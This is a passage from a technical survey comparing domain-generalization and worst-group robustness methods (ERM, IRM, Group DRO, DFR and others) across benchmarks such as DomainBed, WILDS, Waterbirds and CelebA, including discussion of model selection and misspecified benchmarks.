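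The TCRI method comes with a selection rule that needs no test data. TCRI learns two representations, one for the task signal and one for domain-specific features, and penalises dependence between them among examples with the same label. The rule measures this dependence on held-out training data and picks the network with the least, instead of the one with the highest accuracy. On Colored MNIST, the selected networks scored 54.7%, 60.1% and 53.0% on the three domains. The worst score is far above 10%, but a network that ignored the image would score 50% on every domain and be just as stable. Oracle selection found TCRI networks that scored 68.2%, 67.7% and 56.4%, so the rule also missed better networks.

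Salaudeen and Koyejo also added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST, again using oracle selection. When colour matched the label 70% of the time in the new domain, ERM scored 16.3% on the 10% domain. When colour matched only 20% of the time, ERM scored 52.6% and Group DRO 71.4%. Much of the difference arises because colour is right in 80% of the pooled training data in the first case, more often than shape, but in only 63% in the second. Adding one training domain with a reversed bias can therefore improve accuracy more than changing the method. Salaudeen and Koyejo suspect that ERM does well on the usual benchmarks because their test domains are close to mixtures of the training domains.

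### Doubts about the DomainBed datasets

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether these are the right datasets. They see no obvious reason why a network trained only on realistic pictures should recognise cartoons, and a developer who needed a cartoon classifier would label a few cartoons. Nobody knows what accuracy is achievable on such a test, so the methods may all be near the limit or all equally bad. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest medical imaging across hospitals and self-driving across cities as more realistic tasks.

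They also observe that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain clearly changes the relation between image and label. In the others, the domain mainly changes how the images look. Similar scores on sketches are therefore weak evidence about methods designed to remove an unstable shortcut. Colored MNIST does contain such a shortcut, but the result there depends on the model selection rule.

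### How WILDS gathered its data

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) present ten datasets from applications where distribution shift is a known problem. They worked with specialists in each field and adapted existing collections. To qualify, a dataset needed a realistic split between training and test data, several labelled domains to learn from, and a large drop in performance for models trained by ERM.

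Measuring the drop takes care, because a low test score may only mean that the test data are difficult. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes individual heads harder to detect even for a model trained there. Where they could, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included some data from the test domains, and compared the two models on the same test data.

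The designers of WILDS rejected several candidate datasets. One used records of police stops in New York to predict whether a person had a weapon. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help, so the cause was probably noisier data rather than a distribution shift. In product and restaurant reviews, many shifts between product categories or years caused only modest drops in performance. Because WILDS includes only shifts that were harmful, it cannot be used to estimate how often natural shifts are harmful.

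### Hospital slides, camera traps and online comments

Three of the datasets show how different natural domains can be.

Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 image patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. A model must decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals provide the training data, one the validation data and one the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its slides looked the most different, mainly because of how the laboratory stains the tissue. ERM was 93.2% accurate on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% on the validation hospital and 70.3% on the test hospital. Moving one of the ten test slides into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the low test accuracy is not simply due to harder slides.

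The iWildCam dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps around the world. The 182 labels are animal species, plus one for empty photographs, which make up about a third of the dataset. The training, validation and test sets come from different cameras. The score is macro F1, so rare animals count as much as common ones. ERM scored 47.0 on the training cameras and 31.0 on new ones.

**Online comments.** CivilComments contains 448,000 comments on news articles, labelled as toxic or not. The domains are mentions of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim or female, and all of them occur in the training data. Koh and colleagues computed accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments separately for each identity and reported the lowest figure. ERM was 92.2% accurate on average but only 56.0% in the worst group.

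They then trained CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on all the datasets that allowed it. Each dataset has its own measure, so the scores are comparable only within a row, and higher is better:

| Dataset and task | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumours in new hospitals | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam, animals at new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| CivilComments, toxicity in the worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
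| RxRx1, gene treatments in new batches of cells | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, properties of new kinds of molecule | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat, wheat heads in new countries | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| FMoW, land use in later years, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap, wealth in new countries | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon, star ratings by new reviewers | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
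| Py150, code completion in new projects | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

ERM had the best score on eight of the ten datasets. CORAL was slightly ahead on the camera traps, and all three alternatives were clearly ahead on the comments. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM on the comments to sampling every domain equally often during training, which gives more weight to comments from small groups. ERM was trained without this sampling, so the gains are not evidence that the penalties work.

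The tuning, however, favoured ERM. Koh and colleagues generally chose the learning rate and similar settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods. They tuned only the penalty weight separately, trying four values from 1 to 1,000 for IRM. The successful IRM network on Colored MNIST had used a weight of about 91,000. But on the hospital slides they selected the lowest weight they tried, so trying higher weights would probably not have helped.

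Some of IRM's failures may be due to how it was run. On the camera-trap dataset, it did badly even on cameras it had trained on, with a macro F1 of 22.4. Koh and colleagues suspect that the standard estimate of the penalty is biased when a domain has few examples. The median camera had only 194 photographs. Each training step computed the penalty from 16 photographs, by default eight from each of two cameras, although the task had 182 labels.

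The scores in the table are mainly of historical interest, as most of the networks tested are small by current standards. They are still directly comparable with newer scores because, according to the WILDS website, version 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets but left the labelled data and measures unchanged.

### Validation on another hospital

WILDS selects models by their accuracy on validation domains that are neither training nor test domains, such as the fourth hospital. For ERM, this gave test scores as good as or slightly better than validation on the training domains. The largest difference was on the hospital slides, 70.3% against 65.8%. In DomainBed, by contrast, training-domain validation had done better than cross-validation. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain this. Most WILDS datasets have many more domains, and these differ less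 from each other than cartoons and photographs do.

Accuracy on the validation hospital is still a poor predictor of accuracy on the test hospital. CORAL and IRM both scored 86.2% on the validation hospital, slightly more than ERM's 84.9%, but on the test hospital CORAL was 11 points behind ERM and IRM was 6 points behind. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, compared accuracy on the two hospitals after each pass through the training data and found essentially no correlation. ERM's test accuracy also varied greatly between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs on this dataset instead of three.

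### What a hospital or camera label reveals

The three datasets define "domain" differently. In CivilComments, the domain is the mention of an identity, which is also the suspected shortcut, so the domain labels show exactly where that shortcut is. In the other two, the domain is a hospital or a camera location. Many things differ between places at once, so these labels don't single out a shortcut.

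Suppose 80% of the pictures from a camera at a waterhole show impala, and 80% of those from a camera on a forest path show agouti, a large rodent. A network can learn to predict "impala" whenever the waterhole is in the picture. The waterhole appears in only one environment, so IRM cannot compare how it relates to the label across environments. A representation that includes the scenery meets the IRM constraint and has a lower training error than one that leaves it out, so ideal IRM would keep the shortcut. Colored MNIST avoids this problem because both colours occur in every environment.

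Real cameras share some features, such as grass or darkness, that can be compared across cameras, but they differ in which animals live nearby. Koh and colleagues point out that each camera's fixed background and local animals together give it a distinct distribution of labels, which probably encourages a network to associate species with places. These differences in label frequency are also a problem for methods that match features, such as CORAL.

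Koh and colleagues balanced the hospital slides so that half the patches from each hospital contain tumour tissue. Recognising the hospital from the colour of the stain therefore does not help predict the label. The stain causes errors at test time because it is unfamiliar, and IRM does not address this kind of covariate shift. Hospitals may also see different patients and types of cancer, so the appearance of tumours could vary too. A method that removes whatever differs between hospitals might then remove information that helps detect tumours, along with the stain.

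A more specific remedy can work better here. Koh and colleagues cite earlier research that closed the gap between hospitals on a variant of these slides by randomly varying the stain colours in training. This requires someone to know that staining is the problem, whereas IRM and CORAL are meant to use the hospital labels to correct for differences that nobody has identified. WILDS therefore has separate leaderboards for general methods and for those that use colour-specific techniques or pretrained networks.

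### Locating the source of the errors

A low test score does not show which part of a network has failed. Galstyan and colleagues split the error on new domains into four parts by measuring four error rates in turn. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a network has an error of 5% on its training domains. Keeping its features but fitting a new last layer to the test domains gives an error of 12% there. A last layer fitted to the training and test domains together gives 15% on the test domains, and the network's own last layer gives 30%. The four parts are then:

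- 5 points from a poor fit to the training data
- 7 points because the features do not separate the classes well in the test domains
- 3 points because no single last layer suits all the domains
- 15 points because training did not find the best shared last layer

Galstyan and colleagues applied this to two datasets and found different problems. The first was a version of Colored MNIST in which every digit has its own colour in each domain, and new domains have new colours. Most methods misclassified more than 80% of the examples in new domains. Their features still separated the digits within each domain, so the errors came from the last two parts. One method, which penalises domain information in the features, reduced the test error to 9% at the right penalty weight.

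On the hospital slides, the largest part of the better models' error came from features that were poor for a new hospital, which no choice of last layer could have fixed. Making the features more alike across hospitals did not reduce the error. In several runs, even some with ERM, the features for new hospitals got worse as the hospitals became harder to tell apart, although Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link is unclear.

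They then replaced the features with those of a frozen ResNet-50, which had learned from ordinary photographs without labels, and trained only a last layer on the slides. ERM's error on the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, and to 7.0% without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. With the same frozen features, Group DRO had an error of 7.8% and IRM 8.1%. Changing the features reduced the error by about 21 points, while the choice between these three training methods changed it by less than half a point. The frozen network also had a different architecture from the original one, so pretraining may not account for all of the improvement.

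The test hospital was now easier than the validation hospital, where ERM's error was 13.8%. Koh and colleagues had chosen the test hospital because its images looked unusual, but which hospital is hardest evidently depends on the features.

### The 2026 benchmark of multimodal data

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026), Dong, Li and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to models that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets, using ERM and eight specialised methods, which did not include IRM. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random ones, and used training-domain validation to choose between them.

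The datasets cover three tasks. The first is recognising actions, either in first-person videos from three kitchens or in clips of humans, animals and cartoon characters. The second is diagnosing faults in electric motors from vibration and sound under four operating conditions. The third is judging whether the speaker in a video expresses positive or negative sentiment, with three separate collections as domains.

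The table shows average accuracies for ERM and two of the specialised methods. MOOSA adds extra tasks to training, such as predicting one type of input from another. MBCD uses a form of weight averaging, guiding the main network with a second one whose weights are a running average of the main network's weights from earlier training steps. The last column shows results for a model trained on data from the test domain.

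| Task | ERM | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Human, animal and cartoon actions, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM and that none is consistently the best. Their figures support the second conclusion, since MBCD did best on the kitchen videos but worse than ERM on motor faults and sentiment. Weight averaging therefore does not guarantee an improvement, although its effect is hard to isolate because MBCD combines it with other changes.

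The first point seems too pessimistic. Dong and colleagues tested the action datasets with four combinations of video, sound and motion data, which brought the total to ten comparisons of average accuracy. Three methods beat ERM in all ten. MOOSA's lead ranged from 1.0 to 8.3 points, whereas no method in DomainBed had beaten ERM's average by more than one point. The ten comparisons are not independent, because eight of them use the same two datasets, but a method that is ahead on kitchen videos, motor vibrations and sentiment probably has a real advantage. One of the three, JAT, uses adversarial training to make features similar across domains, much as DANN does, and led by 0.5 to 4.1 points. The other two rely mainly on better ways of combining the inputs, so we can learn little about removing shortcuts from their success.

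The gap to the last column is much larger than the differences between methods. MOOSA closed about a third of it on the kitchen videos and less than a tenth on the human, animal and cartoon clips. Dong and colleagues treat the last column as an upper limit, but a model trained on the test domain can also use shortcuts that work there, such as the reversed colours in Colored MNIST. Part of the gap may therefore be impossible to close for any method that has to work in every domain.

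More varied training data made a large difference in some cases. Every method had trouble with the motor faults when trained on only one operating condition, and in the hardest case accuracy was between 2% and 18%. Dong and colleagues infer that much of the apparent progress in the field may come from broader training data rather than better algorithms.

They also tested large pretrained models without any training on the source domains. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from the web, scored 91.1% on the human, animal and cartoon clips. That is 20 points more than MOOSA and almost as much as the model trained on the test domains, though CLIP's training data probably included many cartoons. On the kitchen videos, CLIP scored only 33.0%, and the best pretrained model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, scored 39.7%. ERM, trained on two of the kitchens and tested on the third, reached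 59.8%.

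## Benchmarks scored on the worst-performing group

The domain labels in DomainBed and WILDS usually show where an example came from, which rarely reveals the shortcut a model has used. Another type of benchmark is built around one named shortcut and labels every example for it. The main score is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of class label and shortcut value.

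### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test Group DRO. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the shortcut. This association arose by itself, because few of the men in the collection are blond. These are the group sizes in training, with the middle two in each dataset calculated from the totals:

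| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Dark-haired woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Dark-haired man | about 67,000 | 41% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | about 23,000 | 14% |
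| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

The two shortcuts differ in strength. In Waterbirds, background alone gives the right answer for 95% of the training images. In CelebA, about 98% of the men have dark hair, but so do about three quarters of the women, so a rule that uses only gender can be no more accurate than calling everyone dark-haired. If a model fails on blond men, the rarity of blond hair is probably part of the reason.

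Average accuracy can hide a failure on one group. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of the birds with a matching background, 70% of the landbirds on water and 20% of the waterbirds on land. On 4,795 new pictures with the training proportions, it would get about 4,649 right, or 97%, but its worst-group accuracy would be 20%. Classifying every waterbird on land correctly would raise the average by less than one percentage point.

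Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, to make the rare groups large enough to measure. They could not do the same with CelebA because they had no way to get more photos of blond men. Although CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, the standard error of ERM's worst-group accuracy was 3.7 points on CelebA and 1.9 on Waterbirds.

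### Why Group DRO needs strong regularisation

Group DRO works much better when a network cannot fit its training data perfectly. These are the worst-group test accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues measured with standard training and with two ways of preventing a perfect fit:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
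| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Average accuracy stayed between 91.8% and 97.4% in all twelve cases, so it would have revealed almost nothing.

Under standard training, both methods classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group. A network can memorise 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognise new ones. The strong penalty, which was 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, prevented the network from memorising every example, so some training errors remained. With ERM, these errors were concentrated in the small groups, and worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 35.7%. With Group DRO, it stayed at 97.5%. Regularisation therefore made ERM worse and Group DRO better.

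Group DRO still generalised less well on small groups. With the strong penalty, its accuracy dropped 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 point in the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

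They then compared the methods after a wider search over settings, and added a simple alternative that samples every group equally often. The third dataset is MNLI, grouped by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing":

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
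| ERM | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling alone achieved more than 85% of Group DRO's gain. On MNLI it did worse than ERM, apparently because it gave too much weight to one rare group, whereas Group DRO gained 11 points. IRM gained at most 2.5 points on misaligned examples in Dranker and colleagues' tests of natural language biases. The IRM and Group DRO gains were measured differently, and Group DRO had the advantage of training examples already labelled for the shortcut.

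### Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining

JTT and deep feature reweighting (DFR) need group labels only for a smaller validation set. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, reran both, using such a set to choose the settings and, for DFR, to retrain the last layer:

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.1% | 69.1% | 95.0% | 57.6% |
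| JTT | 88.9% | 71.0% | 88.1% | 66.0% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 86.3% |

Yang and colleagues' Waterbirds averages are not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues. Half of the test birds have the wrong background. Yang and colleagues counted every test picture equally, while Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set. This explains most of the difference between their ERM averages, which are 84% and 97% respectively.

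DFR came close to the original Group DRO scores with far fewer group labels. This supports the argument in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that ERM already learns good features and fails mainly by weighting them badly. The evidence for JTT is much weaker. Its two-point lead on Waterbirds is smaller than the 4.7-point variation between ERM runs, and JTT's results on CelebA varied by almost 12 points.

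A method can also score low in a rerun because of how its settings were searched. In the same study, Group DRO reached only 78.6% on Waterbirds with group labels for all the data, even though Yang and colleagues chose its settings by test accuracy. The lower score may be because their search did not vary the penalty on large weights, which Sagawa and colleagues had found so important, although Group DRO matched its original result on CelebA.

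### Twenty methods and four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random settings per method and dataset, then repeated the best one with three random seeds. All the datasets involve subpopulation shift, a change in the proportions of the groups, which they divide into four kinds. An attribute here is any labelled property other than the class, such as the background:

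- **Spurious correlation.** An attribute predicts the label in training but not at test time.
- **Attribute imbalance.** Some attributes are rare in training, whatever the label.
- **Class imbalance.** Some labels are rare in training.
- **Attribute generalisation.** The test set contains attributes that never occur in training, such as new backgrounds.

One dataset can combine several kinds. Waterbirds has the first three, and CelebA has a spurious correlation and class imbalance.

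The methods fairly consistently improved worst-group accuracy when the main problem was a spurious correlation or class imbalance. They helped little with attribute imbalance and not at all with new attributes. To find out why, Yang and colleagues rebalanced the data either while the network learned its features or only while it learned its last layer. These are the changes in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points:

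| Stage with balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | New attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

A method's good score on Waterbirds therefore gives little reason to expect it to do better on pictures with unfamiliar backgrounds. New attributes, such as these backgrounds, resemble the new domains in DomainBed, where specialised methods also failed to improve much on ERM.

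IRM did not benefit much from a known shortcut. With group labels throughout and settings chosen on the test set, it scored 74.5% in the worst group on Waterbirds, five points more than ERM, and 63.0% on CelebA, where ERM scored 62.6%. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, it scored 34.4% and ERM scored 50.2%.

Raising worst-group accuracy can also lower precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. On CheXpert, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.4%, but the lowest precision of any class fell from 42.3% to 28.5%. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off on several datasets and recommend reporting more than one measure.

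### How much the validation labels matter

To test how much the methods rely on group labels for tuning, Yang and colleagues removed these labels from the validation data and selected models by worst-class accuracy, which requires only ordinary labels. None of the methods had group labels in training here, so Group DRO treated each class as a group. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds, with validation labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with validation labels | CelebA, without |
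|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 69.1% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 73.1% | 78.5% | 68.3% |
| JTT | 71.0% | 71.2% | 66.0% | 48.3% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 89.0% | 86.3% | 73.7% |

Removing the group labels made almost no difference on Waterbirds but lowered the scores of the three specialised methods by 10 to 18 points on CelebA. The labels probably add little on Waterbirds because its validation set is balanced. Half of the waterbirds in it are on land, so a model that relies on the background gets a low score for the whole class. DFR probably benefits in a second way, because balancing the classes in this set also balances the backgrounds within each class. A developer whose validation data have the same bias as the training data would have neither advantage.

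Yang and colleagues conclude that validation labels may be unnecessary, because scores fell by less than two points on average without them. However, for three of the 12 datasets, the scores in their summary do not match the worst-group accuracies in their detailed results. On one X-ray dataset, for example, ERM's score is 50.1% in the summary, but its worst-group accuracy was zero. On the other nine datasets, the average drop without validation labels was 0.9 points for ERM, 1.7 for DFR, 2.6 for Group DRO and 4.2 for JTT.

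The advice to select models by worst-class accuracy is still useful when the groups are unlabelled. On average, models selected this way scored 2.4 points lower than those picked by their test results, while models selected by overall accuracy scored 10.2 points lower. On CheXpert, the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points.

### Scarce data and a bias that persists in validation

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, criticise earlier evaluations for using validation sets with many examples from the rare groups. If the Waterbirds validation set had the same proportions as the training set, only about 14 of its 1,199 pictures would show waterbirds on land. Classifying one of those pictures differently would change the group's accuracy by seven percentage points, which is more than the difference between many methods.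 Sagawa and colleagues had warned that tuning would be noisier with a set like this.

Delzer and Bender therefore used small datasets, both synthetic and real, with a very strong bias in both training and validation. They compared five ways of correcting an image classifier that already relies on a shortcut. Two were Group DRO and DFR, and the other three use techniques for explaining a model's decisions:

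- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** creates slightly altered versions of pictures that would change the model's decision, and uses them to extend the training data.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut, and penalises sensitivity to it.
- **P-ClArC** removes that direction from the representation.

All of these methods except CFKD need group labels. Delzer and Bender ran each of the others once with correct labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy makes a heatmap of the parts of each picture that influenced the decision, then sorts the heatmaps into clusters that may correspond to different strategies. It worked poorly with complex features and very small groups, which is when a developer would most need help.

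The explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. These results call for some caution because Bender also co-invented CFKD, and because the study used Group DRO to repair a network that was already biased, whereas researchers normally use it throughout training. The validation sets contained so few examples from the rare groups that settings were hard to choose, which affected the whole comparison.

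### Scores in 2026

Waterbirds and CelebA are still common tests for new methods. For instance, *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) uses both, along with Colored MNIST, to test a method that learns from unlabelled target data.

A paper from July 2026 gives recent results for Waterbirds. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, cut out the object in each training picture and have an image generator paint four new backgrounds around it. They train the network to represent these versions similarly, then fine-tune it with Group DRO. The table also includes Decompose-and-Compose (DaC), which recombines parts of existing pictures, and results on MetaShift, a dataset of natural photographs:

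| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst | MetaShift, average | MetaShift, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.6% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.4% | 91.6% | 72.9% | 67.1% |
| DFR | 93.3% | 92.3% | 77.5% | 72.8% |
| DaC | 95.3% | 92.4% | 79.6% | 78.3% |
| New backgrounds | 95.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% | 81.7% |

Waterbirds is still useful for detecting methods that fail to remove the shortcut, but no longer for ranking the best ones. The four specialised methods score within one point of each other on the worst group, a smaller difference than the variation between Group DRO runs. Group DRO had already reached 91.4% in 2019. On MetaShift, the scores of the same four methods span almost 15 points.

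Painting new backgrounds also suits Waterbirds unusually well, because the dataset's bias came from pasting birds onto backgrounds. The method requires knowing that the background is the problem, and it could not remove the influence of gender on hair colour in the same way.

### What a known bias is good for

Waterbirds is semi-synthetic, with real birds placed on backgrounds that the experimenters chose to match the bird's habitat in 95% of training images. CelebA is more natural, though researchers still had to decide that gender was the shortcut and label it in every picture. Most methods tested on these datasets target only the one bias identified in each.

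Group DRO can tolerate group labels that are somewhat wrong. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with lipstick in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, for a total of 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for ERM. However, wearing lipstick is closely related to gender, so choosing the substitute label still required a rough idea of which attribute mattered.

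A known bias makes the score interpretable, which is a good reply to the charge that such tests are artificial. The test set's waterbirds on land and on water come from the same set of species, so a large difference in accuracy between them must be due to the background. CelebA allows a less certain conclusion, because blond men may differ from blond women in hair length as well as gender. When a model fails on a new hospital's slides, it is unclear from the score alone whether the stain, the patients or the scanner is responsible.

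This reply is convincing for developers who can name the bias they want to remove. Sagawa and colleagues list laboratory batch effects, artefacts in medical images and patient demographics as cases where groups can be specified in advance. The reply is less convincing for shortcuts that nobody has identified, which are a particular concern with large pretrained models. Yang and colleagues considered only one attribute at a time, and they cite earlier evidence that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. A worst-group score based only on the first shortcut could rise even as the model relied more on the second.

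## Audits of whether benchmarks contain a harmful shift in the bias

A test set can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut works badly in it. Waterbirds meets this condition because its designers put half of the test birds on the wrong background, but natural collections may not. Dranker and colleagues' case for naturalistic tests therefore depends on whether a natural bias changes enough between training and test data to hurt a model that relies on it. The bias apparently doesn't change enough in many popular benchmarks.

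### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, by plotting each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. Both axes use a probit scale, which spreads out differences near 0% and 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%.

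On many pairs of datasets the points lay close to a straight line, and models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Training data | Test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of objects | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version | 219 | 0.996 |
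| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Training longer, changing the hyperparameters or using between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set moved models along the line but not away from it. The hospital slides in Camelyon17 were an exception. Models that were 95% accurate on the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on the test hospital.

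Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that researchers have often taken this pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in practice. Such shortcuts raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy, so if they were common, the models with the highest ID accuracy should often have among the lowest OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They stress that some shifts produce no line and advise against working only on ID accuracy.

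Miller and colleagues' mathematical explanation of the line also does not cover shifts that reverse a shortcut. In their model, each class is a cloud of points around a mean, and the shift moves the means in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction a classifier uses, so the shift affects all classifiers in much the same way. Reversing a shortcut instead moves the means along the feature that biased models use. Miller and colleagues note that the line can break down if someone who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift.

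### When a weakened shortcut still pays

Suppose one model classifies animals only by background and is right 90% of the time in distribution. Another uses only the animal's shape and is right 75% of the time everywhere. In a new collection where the background indicates the correct animal 80% of the time, the background model's accuracy drops ten points but is still five points higher than the shape model's. If the background indicates the correct animal only 10% of the time, the background model is 65 points less accurate than the shape model. The ranking changes once the background model's accuracy falls below 75%.

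Other models might use the background for a random share s of the pictures and shape for the rest. Their ID accuracy is 75 + 15s. Their OOD accuracy is 75 + 5s in the collection where the background is 80% reliable, and 75 − 65s where it is 10% reliable. Each extra point of ID accuracy therefore raises OOD accuracy by a third of a point in the first collection and lowers it by more than four points in the second. A plot of these models would show accuracy on the line in the milder test, even though they rely on the shortcut just as much as in the harsher one.

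Most networks combine features, which makes a shortcut harder to expose. Suppose background and shape each provide a normally distributed score with the same variance, the two scores are independent among pictures with the same label, and a model weights them in the best way for the training distribution. The calculated accuracies are:

| Background right at test | Background only | Both features | Shape only |
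|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 90% | 93% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% | 75% |
| 66% | 66% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 21% | 75% |

The combined model does worse than the shape model only when the background predicts the label correctly less than about 66% of the time. A test set could therefore contain a bias 20 points weaker than in training, and models that use it could still score higher. But the bias doesn't have to reverse to hurt the combined model. At 50% the background carries no information, and the noise it adds makes the combined model worse.

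### Misspecified benchmarks

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test reliance on shortcuts but contains no shift that makes such reliance harmful (*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, 2025). A model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on such a benchmark (Stanford HAI, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, 2025).

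The study derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. A forerunner, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the condition simply: outside the training distribution, either the shortcut's correlation with the label must reverse, or the shortcut's signal must become weak enough compared with its noise. The last two rows of the table above show one case of each.

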